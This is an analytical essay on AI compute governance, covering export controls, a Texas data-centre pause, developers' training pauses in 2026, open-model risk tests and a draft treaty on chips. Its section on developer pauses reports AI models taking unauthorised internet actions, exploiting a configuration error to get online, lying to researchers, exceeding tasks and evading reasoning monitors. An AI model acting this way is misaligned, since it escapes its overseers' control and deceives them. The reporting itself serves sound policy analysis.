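### Whether it matters where chips are made

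American export controls offer some evidence that governments can affect who gets chips, since China has acquired only a small share of recent AI computing capacity, even counting smuggled chips.

Governments also spend heavily to get chip factories built at home, but this may matter less than it seems. If very powerful AI arrives within a few years, new factories will come too late. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and took more than four years to start volume production there. If AI improves slowly instead, the countries that use it most widely will gain the most, whoever makes the chips. Chips also tend to go wherever they earn the most, and a company that can't buy them can often rent them abroad. On this view, an export ban works like a tax, raising the price of chips in the target country without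 stopping the flow.

The argument that existing models and compute already fix future risk is weaker if powerful AI arrives in five or ten years. It is also weaker as an objection to controls on sales than to subsidies for factories. Within about two years, a restriction on chip sales can affect which models a country can train. A restriction on chip-making equipment can do so within about five. Controls that are partly evaded can still have a large effect. Sanctions did not stop Russia from exporting oil, but it had to sell at a discount of roughly $15 to $20 a barrel in 2024 and 2025. If two countries have equally good models, the one with ten times as many chips can still run ten times as many copies.

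Moving a factory from one country to another has little effect on the total number of chips or the risks that depend on that total. It does affect who could stop the supply later, since a government can close or license a factory on its own territory but needs another government's cooperation to do so abroad. The location of factories would therefore matter much more for enforcing a chip freeze in the 2030s than for slowing AI in 2027.

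### The Texas pause on data centres

In 2026 Texas tried to hold back data centres at two points. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres seeking to connect to the state's power grid (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The same day, the grid operator, ERCOT, stopped approving connections for data centres of 75 megawatts or more. On 21 September, Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to halt data centre permits until the audit was complete. This second order had no fixed end date (Mondaq, 2026, *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting*).

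The regulator resumed issuing permits on 16 November, after an eight-week pause. The governor's office had said that ERCOT had finished gathering information, though ERCOT had not yet published any findings. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* points out that a permit to build does not grant a connection to the grid, and that there was no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted its own pause. Many people had nevertheless taken the return of permits to mean that the whole freeze was over. ERCOT's reports are due by 10 December, and the state's utility commission plans to discuss them on 17 December.

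The pause shows that a state government can stop grid connections within a day. The amount of computing capacity it prevented is harder to estimate. More than 1,800 projects were waiting to connect, and together they requested over 474 gigawatts, about five times the most that the Texas grid has ever supplied. Most of them would never have been built under any policy, so the whole queue overstates the effect of the pause. When ERCOT sorted the projects in September, it put only 66 gigawatts in its top tier, about a seventh of the queue. Even that is roughly six times what all the world's AI chips would have drawn at the start of the year.

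Some developers could also avoid the grid. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, finds that the projects going ahead, such as a plant Chevron is building for Microsoft without a grid connection, have their own power supply and a customer. Kern also cites a report by FracTracker and Public Citizen that, within days of the September order, the regulator mailed preliminary approvals for three gas-fired power projects meant to supply data centres. Abbott's press secretary said no permits had been approved.

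A longer halt may follow. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*, Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November's election and takes office in January, has promised an immediate moratorium until lawmakers agree on stricter rules. Even if she stopped every project in Texas, many of the chips would go to data centres in other states or countries, because the leading AI companies want more chips than they can get. The halt would reduce the world's installed compute only to the extent that those sites ran short of power or space.

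### What developers held back in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed their own work several times in the second half of the year. Most of the early pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error on many tasks.

| Start | What the developer held back | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
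| By 1 September | Some of Anthropic's reinforcement learning | Temporary |
| 20 September | Training of OpenAI's most capable models | 11 days |
| Late September | Release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled; a successor came out about seven weeks later |
| November | Initial training of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's August pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. The company used it to strengthen its research environments and monitoring, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's pause came after agents in its own test environments took unauthorised action on the internet. Later in September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable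 models. It resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026).

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled it. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that the model ignored instructions during internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

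The public therefore never got GPT-6.1 Astra, but the cancellation delayed the next increase in capability by only weeks, until the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model the company has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. In some tests it was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

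Anthropic disclosed its longer delay in the October filing for its stock market listing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that the company wanted better protection against theft of its weights before it trained a new base model. Anthropic also warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the training would start in January instead of November, or later if the safeguards were not good enough by then. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models.

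Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one, and that the company alone decides when its safeguards are ready. It does accept that something in the schedule changed, because a false statement in a listing document carries legal risk. New versions of Fable and Mythos still came out on 9 November. Anthropic agreed in October to independent assessment by METR, which may make later pauses easier to check.

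Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new advanced model to help build the next one. METR has found that help from AI makes Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. If all of that help came from the newest model, two weeks without it would delay progress by about one week. The actual delay is shorter because researchers can keep using the previous model. By the same reasoning, the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei recommends would delay progress by at most 30 to 45 days for each new model.

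These cases are good evidence that a developer can stop a training run or a release within days when it wants to. Each company chose when to pause and when to resume, so the cases give little evidence that anyone else could force a developer to stop.

### The marginal-risk test for open models

Open-weight releases need the most careful comparison with a baseline, because nobody can reverse them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a six-step test. An analyst first describes a specific threat, such as criminals using a model to write personalised scam emails, then estimates how serious the threat already is without open models and how well existing defences deal with it. The analyst then looks for evidence of how much risk an open model adds, assesses how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions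 and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse and found that most had skipped some of them. For example, researchers might show that a model gives accurate information about a dangerous virus but not check whether a search engine gives the same information. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues avoided this mistake because the people without AI could still use the internet.

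Developers' safety policies also rely on marginal risk. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 contained a similar clause, on the grounds that the extra risk attributable to Anthropic would be small.

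The reasoning is sound for a single decision, because if criminals can already download an equivalent model, strict safeguards on a second one mostly inconvenience honest users. But if every developer has such a clause, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them. OpenAI's conditions limit how far it could weaken its safeguards, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

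### How small additions accumulate

Suppose a regulator allows any release that adds no more than 0.2 percentage points to the annual hazard. Ten developers each publish a model that adds 0.1 points. Every model passes, and the hazard rises by one percentage point. If that increase lasts for 20 years, it alone gives an 18% chance of catastrophe. The regulator never approved the total increase, because it judged each release against a baseline that included the earlier ones.

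People who defend the marginal test reply that the risks from similar models don't simply add up, because an attacker who already has one model gains little from a second like it. If each release added half as much as the one before, ten of them would add just under 0.2 percentage points in total. Defences may also improve between releases. Even if every release added the same 0.1 percentage points, refusing the tenth would reduce the hazard by only that amount, so the test is right for that model even when the total is unacceptable.

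The reply works better for some releases than for others. Most open-weight models are no more capable than models people can already download, so they probably add very little. The exceptions are models that can do something no earlier open model could, and a series of these could add up much as the objection describes.

A regulator could deal with accumulation by comparing the hazard with a fixed baseline, such as its level before the first release. It would then allow two of the ten models and block the third. But developers would hurry to publish before others used up the allowance, and the third model might be safer or more useful than the first two. The regulator could instead limit the total hazard and let developers compete for shares of it on the strength of their safeguards, but it would need much better estimates of risk than anyone has now.

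### If someone else will do it anyway

Developers often argue that holding back is pointless because a competitor will soon release something equivalent. Even if that is true, holding back still delays the harm:

risk avoided ≈ added hazard × length of the delay

If releasing a model adds 0.5 percentage points to the annual hazard and a rival releases a comparable model four months later, a developer that never releases its model avoids about 0.17 percentage points of risk (0.5 × 4 ÷ 12). If no rival followed, the developer would avoid 5 percentage points over ten years.

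The result changes a great deal if the rival might not follow. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it releases its model after four months and a 10% chance that nobody releases one for ten years. The expected reduction in risk is then 0.9 × 0.17 + 0.1 × 5, or about 0.65 percentage points, almost four times the 0.17 points expected if the rival is certain to release after four months. Someone who is 90% sure that restraint is pointless should therefore give considerable weight to the other 10%.

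A delay is also worth more if people use it to build defences. If four months of work permanently reduced the added hazard from 0.5 to 0.4 percentage points a year, it would avoid another percentage point of risk over the following ten years, six times as much as the delay itself. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September is a small example. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company set agents to break out of its research environments, and that the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own systems. Fixing the open-source flaws also protects everyone else who uses that software. Anthropic says that its delay helped it find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Neither company's account shows how much of this work it would have done without a pause.

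Restraint is even more valuable if others copy it. If holding back gives a 10% chance that the rival also waits an extra five years, the expected benefit rises by 0.25 percentage points (0.1 × 0.5 × 5). A release can also speed up the rival by letting it train on the new model's answers. In that case, holding back also delays the rival, so four months is an underestimate.

In other cases the formula overstates the value of a delay. If a careful developer holds back and a careless one releases first, people may come to depend on the model with weaker safeguards. Defenders may also need the new model, as Hugging Face did in July. A developer that delays a release may still use the model internally, as OpenAI did with the unreleased model behind most of that attack. If chips accumulate during the delay, the next model may be more dangerous than the one it replaced.

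### Acting alone and acting together

The delay depends on who holds back. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The table applies these gaps to a release that adds 0.5 percentage points a year. In the table, "a few months" is three months, and the five years in the last row is an invented figure.

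| Who holds back | Time until someone else releases an equivalent | Risk avoided |
|---|---|---|
| One American company | 3 months | 0.13 percentage points |
| All American companies | 6 to 12 months | 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points |
| American and Chinese companies | 5 years | 2.5 percentage points |

When companies decide separately, each treats the others' plans as part of its baseline. Suppose two of them are ready to publish equivalent models on the same day. Measured against that baseline, each release adds nothing, because the other model will be available anyway. Yet together they add the full 0.5 percentage points a year. If the companies decide jointly, the baseline no longer includes either release. Applying a marginal-risk test to one company at a time can therefore allow an outcome that both would reject if they could agree.

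A joint rule also keeps a company from losing ground to its competitors while it waits, because they have to wait too. This may be partly why Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself but wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days of every leading developer. Global News gives a less flattering explanation, that investors press AI companies to keep releasing models. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei has also said that holding Mythos back from February to June probably used up much of Anthropic's lead of several months. If so, a single company can delay like this only a few times before it stops being a leader, and after that its restraint has little effect on what the most capable available model can do.

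An agreement among companies to hold back lasts only as long as every member keeps to it. Suppose five companies make such an agreement, each has a 5% chance of breaking it in any year, and the others follow as soon as one does. The agreement would last about four years on average and lower risk by about 2 percentage points, twelve times as much as a four-month delay by one company. With ten companies, it would last about two years and lower risk by about 1 percentage point. An agreement that leaves out a capable developer fails even sooner, because that developer can release its model without breaking any promise.

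## Whether the existing stock can be reduced or brought under control

Governments could also register the chips that companies have already installed, move them to inspected sites, limit what they run, or destroy them. People who argue that existing chips commit the world to some level of risk usually assume that governments will do none of this, just as researchers assume in their central estimates of committed CO2 that owners will run their power plants for the usual number of years.

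One of the most detailed plans for existing chips is the draft treaty discussed earlier, published in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe, possibly for decades. A technical body would run the system, and an Executive Council, initially made up of the two governments, could veto its decisions. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

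### Which chips the draft treaty covers

The draft covers any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity, whether the chips share a building or a fast network connection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. (The draft counts 16-bit operations, while Epoch counts 8-bit ones, so the two measures can differ for some chips.)

Each government would have 120 days to find the covered clusters on its territory, register them and bring them into declared facilities. It would then update the register every 90 days. Anyone moving chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Even a broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

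Under the plan, owners would keep their chips. A large data centre could stay where it is if inspectors could monitor it. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would move into bigger facilities, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The plan starts with the largest clusters, which are the easiest to find and could train a dangerous model fastest.

| Capacity of cluster (H100-equivalents) | Target date for monitoring |
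|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | Day 1 |
| Over 1,000 | Day 10 |
| Over 100 | Day 100 |
| 16 to 100 | Within two years |

The last row runs past the 120-day deadline. Scher and colleagues expect owners to have reported every covered cluster by day 100, but they allow two years to find the small ones that nobody reported. They expect these small clusters to matter little for the total, because a few large data centres hold the vast majority of chips.

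Small, unmonitored clusters matter more for misuse. Sixteen H100s are enough to run the smallest version of Ergo, one of the strongest open-weight models. Even if everyone obeyed the treaty, a group with half a million dollars could go on running such a model unsupervised, because nobody can recall the weights. Inspectors could still forbid a particular model in monitored data centres, even if copies of it existed elsewhere.

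### What owners could still do with their chips

Companies could continue to run existing models such as those behind ChatGPT. The draft limits training according to the number of operations it takes.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and developers may use only listed methods |
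| Over 10²⁴ operations | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of a model from before the treaty | Banned above 10²³ operations |

Training the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times as many as the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and because better algorithms will produce more capable models with the same number of operations.

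The last row shows how much adaptation this treaty's training freeze permits. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, developers could add at most 0.1% more in a single run. Fine-tuning on the scale of Toolformer would just fit within that limit, but many of the other enhancements that Davidson and colleagues reviewed could exceed it.

The draft treaty would let factories keep producing AI chips as long as inspectors tracked each chip from manufacture to installation. The Executive Council could cap annual production at a level that replaces ageing chips and allows modest growth. Without a cap, a country could build up a large stock under the treaty and then leave.

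### How inspectors would check

Inspectors would work inside the declared data centres, where they could install tamper-proof cameras, measure electricity use, heat and network traffic, and require operators to declare what each group of chips is being used for. They could test a declaration by running the same job again and comparing the results. If inspectors could not tell whether chips were being used within the rules, the operator would have to switch them off.

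Nuclear inspectors already work similarly on a large scale. Scher and colleagues report that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 declared facilities, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. But a seal on a uranium container only has to show that nobody has opened it, whereas a monitored chip has to keep working for its owner.

The draft provides for challenge inspections of suspicious sites outside the system. The host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. However, the Executive Council must approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Each country would therefore depend on its own intelligence services and on whistleblowers, to whom the draft promises asylum. A refusal would also look suspicious, and the draft lets members act against a violator on credible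 evidence, with military action as a last resort.

The checks work best if training is the only dangerous activity. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, it was not obvious that running existing models could do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. METR's finding that AI help nearly doubles Anthropic's pace suggests that this has changed. If running a model can advance forbidden research, inspectors also have to read customers' and researchers' work to know what the model is being used for. Scher and colleagues warn that this monitoring is more invasive and might become impossible as models improve. The draft therefore suits the models of 2025 better than those of late 2026.

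### Restrictions on research

A treaty that controlled only chips would become less effective as algorithms improved, so the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover better ways to train general-purpose models, methods for training across scattered sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The technical body would sort this work into controlled research, which may continue under supervision, and banned research, which nobody may fund, publish or teach. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

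To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that only hundreds of people are critical to building the strongest models. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI. Governments could probably keep track of the companies' technical staff, but not of everyone who might have a useful idea.

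Some scientists would lose their jobs under the ban, and a government could pay them to do something else. An international centre founded in 1994 did this for former Soviet nuclear scientists, to keep them in peaceful work.

### How many chips governments could trace

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could trace 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten, whose author helped write Plan A. Most of the chips are in data centres that use a whole power plant's electricity, and the two countries could find most of the others through sales records. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, similarly says in the interview published by Rodriguez and Cox that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare.

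The AI Futures Project has also estimated how much AI computing power China could divert if it began a competent effort a year before the deal and the United States enforced the deal well. The 80% interval is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's total, so half a percent is a reasonable middle value. By this estimate, the untraced 1.5% is close to the worst case. Half a percent is still a substantial amount for one country. China has about 8% of the world's total when the deal begins in Plan A, so it would be diverting about 6% of its own computing power.

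Astral Codex Ten also applies the 98.5% figure to China's chips alone. That would be much more reassuring, because 1.5% of China's share is only about 0.1% of the world's total.

Evidence of smuggling provides a partial check on these estimates. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and investigative reporting that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had gone missing or been diverted to China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 mentioned earlier, which allows for undetected smuggling, is about 3% of the world's stock, compared with the 1.5% that the AI Futures Project expects to remain untraced. The two are compatible if most smuggled chips ended up in large data centres that inspectors could find anyway, but the scale of smuggling suggests that sales records alone would miss many chips.

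### Why the same percentage leaves more chips each year

If governments always traced 98.5% of the world's chips, the number they missed would grow as fast as the stock. The table uses the earlier projections for 2026 and 2027, and its last row uses the Plan A scenario's figure of about 200 million H100-equivalents.

| Date | World stock | 0.5% of it | 1.5% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 20 million | 100,000 | 300,000 |
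| End of 2026 | 53 million | 265,000 | 795,000 |
| End of 2027 | 137 million | 685,000 | 2.1 million |
| Start of 2029 | 200 million | 1 million | 3 million |

The 3 million in the bottom row is more than OpenAI used for research, training and serving customers combined in December 2025. A later search would therefore miss more computing than an equally thorough search now, even if algorithms did not improve.

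Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on this absolute number. A model becomes dangerous at some level of capability (C* in the earlier formula), and the number of chips other people own does not change how much training it takes to get there. The proportion matters instead for whether a secret project could overtake the supervised ones. Plan A relies mainly on that comparison.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that if China hid 1.5% of its own chips, it would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with them. A secret project with 0.5% of the world's chips would have about four times as many, but the earlier slowdown formula suggests that it would still progress about nine times more slowly than OpenAI if each improvement in algorithms makes the next one harder to find (b = 1). OpenAI was using about 11% of the world's working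 chips at the end of 2025, or 22 times the secret project's share. The project could move faster if it copied published algorithms, and Plan A requires companies to publish their research. But its chips would wear out, and inspectors in the chip factories would make it hard to replace them.

### Safeguards in new chips and old ones

*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* explains that inspectors need physical access to existing chips because these were not designed for remote inspection. Manufacturers could build safeguards into new chips, such as a secure way to report their location or prove what they are running, which would let inspectors do much of their work remotely.

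If every new chip had safeguards, the share of capacity covered by safeguards would depend on how fast new chips replaced or outnumbered the old ones. The middle column of the table assumes a mean service life of five years.

| Years after the first protected chips | Stock grows 2.6 times a year | Owners only replace failed chips | Strict chip freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 18% | 0% |
| 2 | 85% | 33% | 0% |
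| 3 | 94% | 45% | 0% |
| 5 | 99% | 63% | 0% |

At recent growth rates, safeguards built into new chips would cover most computing capacity within a year. Under a strict chip freeze, they would cover none because no protected chips would be added, and more than half of the old stock would still be working after three years. A government that wants both a freeze and remote monitoring should therefore either require the safeguards well before the freeze or exempt protected replacements from it.

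Even where the percentages in the growth column are high, the number of old chips without safeguards falls only as those chips fail, and that number is what matters for a secret project.

Manufacturers also can't start adding safeguards to chips immediately. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that safeguards strong enough to resist a government secretly trying to defeat them would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions could be ready within months. If development took three years and the stock of chips kept growing by a factor of 2.6 each year, there would be almost 18 times as many unprotected chips at the end as at the start.

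Cameras, seals and power meters work with chips that are already installed because they sit outside the chip. Inspectors can also replace the cables between chips with slower ones. This would hinder training more than running a finished model, because training with 2025 methods requires chips to exchange far more data. Kokotajlo would like engineers to turn this idea into "inference-only retrofit kits". The method depends on current algorithms, which is one reason the draft restricts research on training across scattered sites.

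Manufacturers could also issue a software update that makes existing chips report their location, but owners could refuse to install it, and a capable government could probably defeat it. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that more secure retrofits would take one or two years if governments already knew where the chips were. Registering chips now would therefore help even a government that has not decided whether to restrict them.

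### Cost, sovereignty and lost computing

Monitoring would be cheap by the industry's standards. Kokotajlo puts the initial hardware at less than $10 billion and later spending at perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. Investors would lose much more, because many have paid for chips expecting to train better models. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

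Destroying the chips would cost far more than monitoring them. At the end of 2025 there were 20 million H100-equivalents, and if governments paid the price of an H100 for each, buying them all would cost between $440 billion and $700 billion. The actual cost would probably be lower, since newer chips provide more computing per dollar. The US government could not avoid paying by confiscating the chips, because the Constitution requires it to compensate owners when it takes private property for public use.

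Governments may object even more strongly to foreign inspectors, particularly in military and intelligence data centres. The draft would allow more automated monitoring and fewer visits at the most sensitive sites, but Scher and colleagues admit that countries might find this unequal treatment unfair. A government might also agree at first and change its mind later. Astral Codex Ten points out that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years and that the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in 2026, three years after its suspension.

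Others fear that controls on chips would lead to surveillance of everyone's computer. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that ordinary devices are very poor substitutes for AI chips. It cites an estimate from Plan A that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the world's phones and computers, which no government could organise in secret. The largest successful training run across scattered sites has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used AI chips. This reply is good for now but weakens as algorithms improve.

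The treaty would also delay benefits that better models might bring, such as new medicines. Because it permits existing models and specialised ones, the loss would be smaller than under a plan to destroy the chips. Kokotajlo thinks even models frozen at today's level would, over the next 20 years, change the world about as much as the internet did. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is without the treaty. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable, but someone who puts the chance at 0.1% could reasonably decide the treaty is not worth the delay.

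A country that keeps its chips can also break the deal more easily. It could take over its own data centres and start a forbidden training run before anyone could stop it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk but think strong monitoring and a real willingness to enforce the treaty would be enough. Plan A addresses the risk with mutually assured compute destruction, which would remove the newer data centres if the deal collapsed.

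### When fewer chips are enough

Better algorithms are the most serious long-term problem for any attempt to control chips. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* argues that governments can find every relevant data centre as long as a leading model takes more than 100,000 chips to train. Suppose a future model with some dangerous ability takes 100,000 chips. If training becomes three times as efficient every year, 16 chips could do the same job in the same time after about eight years, and the draft treaty would no longer require anyone to declare them. This would take about four years if training became 10 times as efficient every year, and about 22 years if it became 1.5 times as efficient.

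To keep the same level of protection, the coalition would have to lower its limit as fast as algorithms improved. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would fall below a single H100 in about two and a half years. Inspectors would then need to monitor individual chips and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues consider such monitoring undesirable even if it were possible, and they see restrictions on research as less bad.

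The restrictions would be useful even if they only slowed progress. Slowing it from a factor of 3 a year to a factor of 1.5 would give governments another 14 years in this example. A single discovery could still use up several of those years at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the computation needed for training about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

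### What the destruction of chemical weapons left behind

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that governments can dismantle a dangerous stock and let others verify that they have done so. Its members must declare and destroy their chemical weapons and the facilities that made them. According to Scher and colleagues, countries have declared 97 production facilities, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them.

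That count includes only what governments declared. Destroying the plants did not remove the knowledge of how to make the weapons, which chemists can still find in the literature, so a government could start again without rediscovering anything. The convention therefore also restricts trade in the ingredients and allows inspections of suspicious sites, and it must do so indefinitely.

Destroying AI chips would likewise leave the weights and published algorithms in place. Anyone who later acquired enough chips could resume from roughly where developers had stopped, so the length of the delay would depend on how quickly someone could make new ones. If governments destroyed every chip but left the factories running, deliveries at the rate projected for 2026 would replace the entire end-of-2025 stock in about seven months. Scher and colleagues think that if governments closed the factories too,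 a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the industry, which would give others time to notice and intervene.

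## How to assess claims that AI is already locked in

The claim that existing AI fixes future risk depends on four premises:

- Existing chips, models, methods and habits of use will persist.
- People will go on using them.
- That use will produce the risk in question.
- No later decision can change this.

The claim holds only if all four premises are true. If someone gives each premise an 80% chance and treats them as independent, they should give the whole claim about 41%. The figure could be as high as 80% if the premises tend to be true together, or as low as 20% if each tends to fail when the others hold. People who make the claim usually offer good evidence for one premise, most often that published weights will persist, and assume the others.

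The premise about later decisions is the hardest to check. Writers on economics, climate policy and technology have developed several versions of it, most without AI in mind.

### How an early lead can become permanent

In 1985 the economist Paul David used the typewriter keyboard to explain how a technology can outlast better ones. He believed August Dvorak's keyboard was much better than the standard QWERTY layout. But few people learned Dvorak because the machines were hard to find, and the machines were hard to find because few people had learned it. According to the encyclopedia article *Path Dependence*, David named three conditions for such cases: a system's parts must fit together, each user gains when others choose the same technique, and investments last a long time. Railways meet all three, and new lines have nearly always copied the track width of the lines they join, even when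 engineers preferred another.

Brian Arthur, another economist, turned the idea into a model in 1989. Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Some prefer A and some prefer B, but everyone also gains an amount r for each earlier buyer of the technology they choose. A buyer who prefers A by an amount d will still choose B if

B's lead over A > d ÷ r

If d is 10 and r is 0.5, everyone chooses B once it leads by more than 20 buyers, even if A would have served them better in the long run. A run of luck among the first few buyers can therefore decide the result.

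This version mainly supports the premise that people will keep using what they have. AI seems to meet David's conditions, since programmers write software for the chips that most companies already own. But path dependence only explains why people stay with one technology, not how dangerous it is. An industry stuck with one company's chips may be no riskier than one stuck with another's. Path dependence matters more when the options differ in safety. For example, if developers built all their tools around models that reason in unreadable numbers, returning to readable reasoning would get harder every year.

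### Whether costly mistakes last

Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, objected that economists were using "path dependence" for three different situations. Sometimes an early choice lasts but does no harm, as when a child starts parting their hair on the left and never stops. Sometimes people choose sensibly and later discover a better option that they could not have known about at the time. Sometimes people know of a better option that is worth switching to and still fail to take it. Only the last is an avoidable mistake. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that people often mistake evidence of the first two, which are common, for evidence of the third.

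Liebowitz and Margolis doubted that avoidable mistakes last long, because anyone who loses by a mistake has a reason to look for a way out. David had repeated a claim that typists recover the cost of learning the Dvorak keyboard within ten days. If that were true, employers could profit by retraining their typists, so the fact that they didn't is a reason to doubt the claim. In a later survey, Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) found no empirical support in private markets for claims of lock-in to inferior outcomes, but added that less is known outside markets.

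Much of the risk from AI lies outside markets in this sense. A typist who switches keyboards keeps the benefit, but a company that gives up a dangerous model bears the loss while most of the benefit goes to strangers, some not yet born, who cannot pay it to do so. The objection is therefore strong against the claim that the world is stuck with one supplier's chips, but weak against the claim that companies will keep imposing a risk on everyone else, because someone other than the buyers and sellers, usually a government, has to correct that.

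### Carbon lock-in and Collingridge's dilemma

Gregory Unruh coined the term "carbon lock-in" in his 1999 doctoral thesis and expanded on it in an article the following year. He argued that fossil fuels persist because technologies and institutions developed together. Power stations, roads and engines support companies, professions, government departments and everyday habits, and these in turn support more power stations, roads and engines. This version of lock-in also relies on continued use, but it adds a political reason for that use, since organisations that profit from a system help write its rules. Data centres could gain similar political support from their owners, suppliers and the towns that tax them.

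Unruh's thesis was titled *Escaping Carbon Lock-In*, so he thought lock-in could be escaped. Britain got about 40% of its electricity from coal in 2012 and closed its last coal power station in 2024. It could do so partly because it had gas and wind power to replace the coal. But a country that wanted to stop using AI models might have no such replacement.

David Collingridge described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, change has become slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

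Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that are easy to correct if they turn out to be mistaken, rather than concluding that control becomes impossible. For AI, that favours offering a model through a hosted service before publishing its weights. The dilemma may also be weaker for some AI risks than it was for cars, because researchers described loss of control and help with biological weapons long before any model came close to either. By contrast, hardly anyone predicted that thousands of people would protest when a company replaced a chatbot.

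### A point of no return before any catastrophe

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind Plan A, made the premise about later decisions explicit in a 2020 blog post, *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. He argued that people planning their work should care about the day they lose most of their ability to reduce the risk, which could come years before any disaster. In one of his examples, fairly weak AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition to slowing them down is impossible to overcome. In another, persuasive AI has made public debate so partisan that no government will take the danger seriously.

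Kokotajlo later added, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, that the point could easily come before the world economy starts to grow noticeably faster. If so, the absence of dramatic change is not very reassuring, and a claim that the point has passed is very hard to test, since the years before and after it might look the same.

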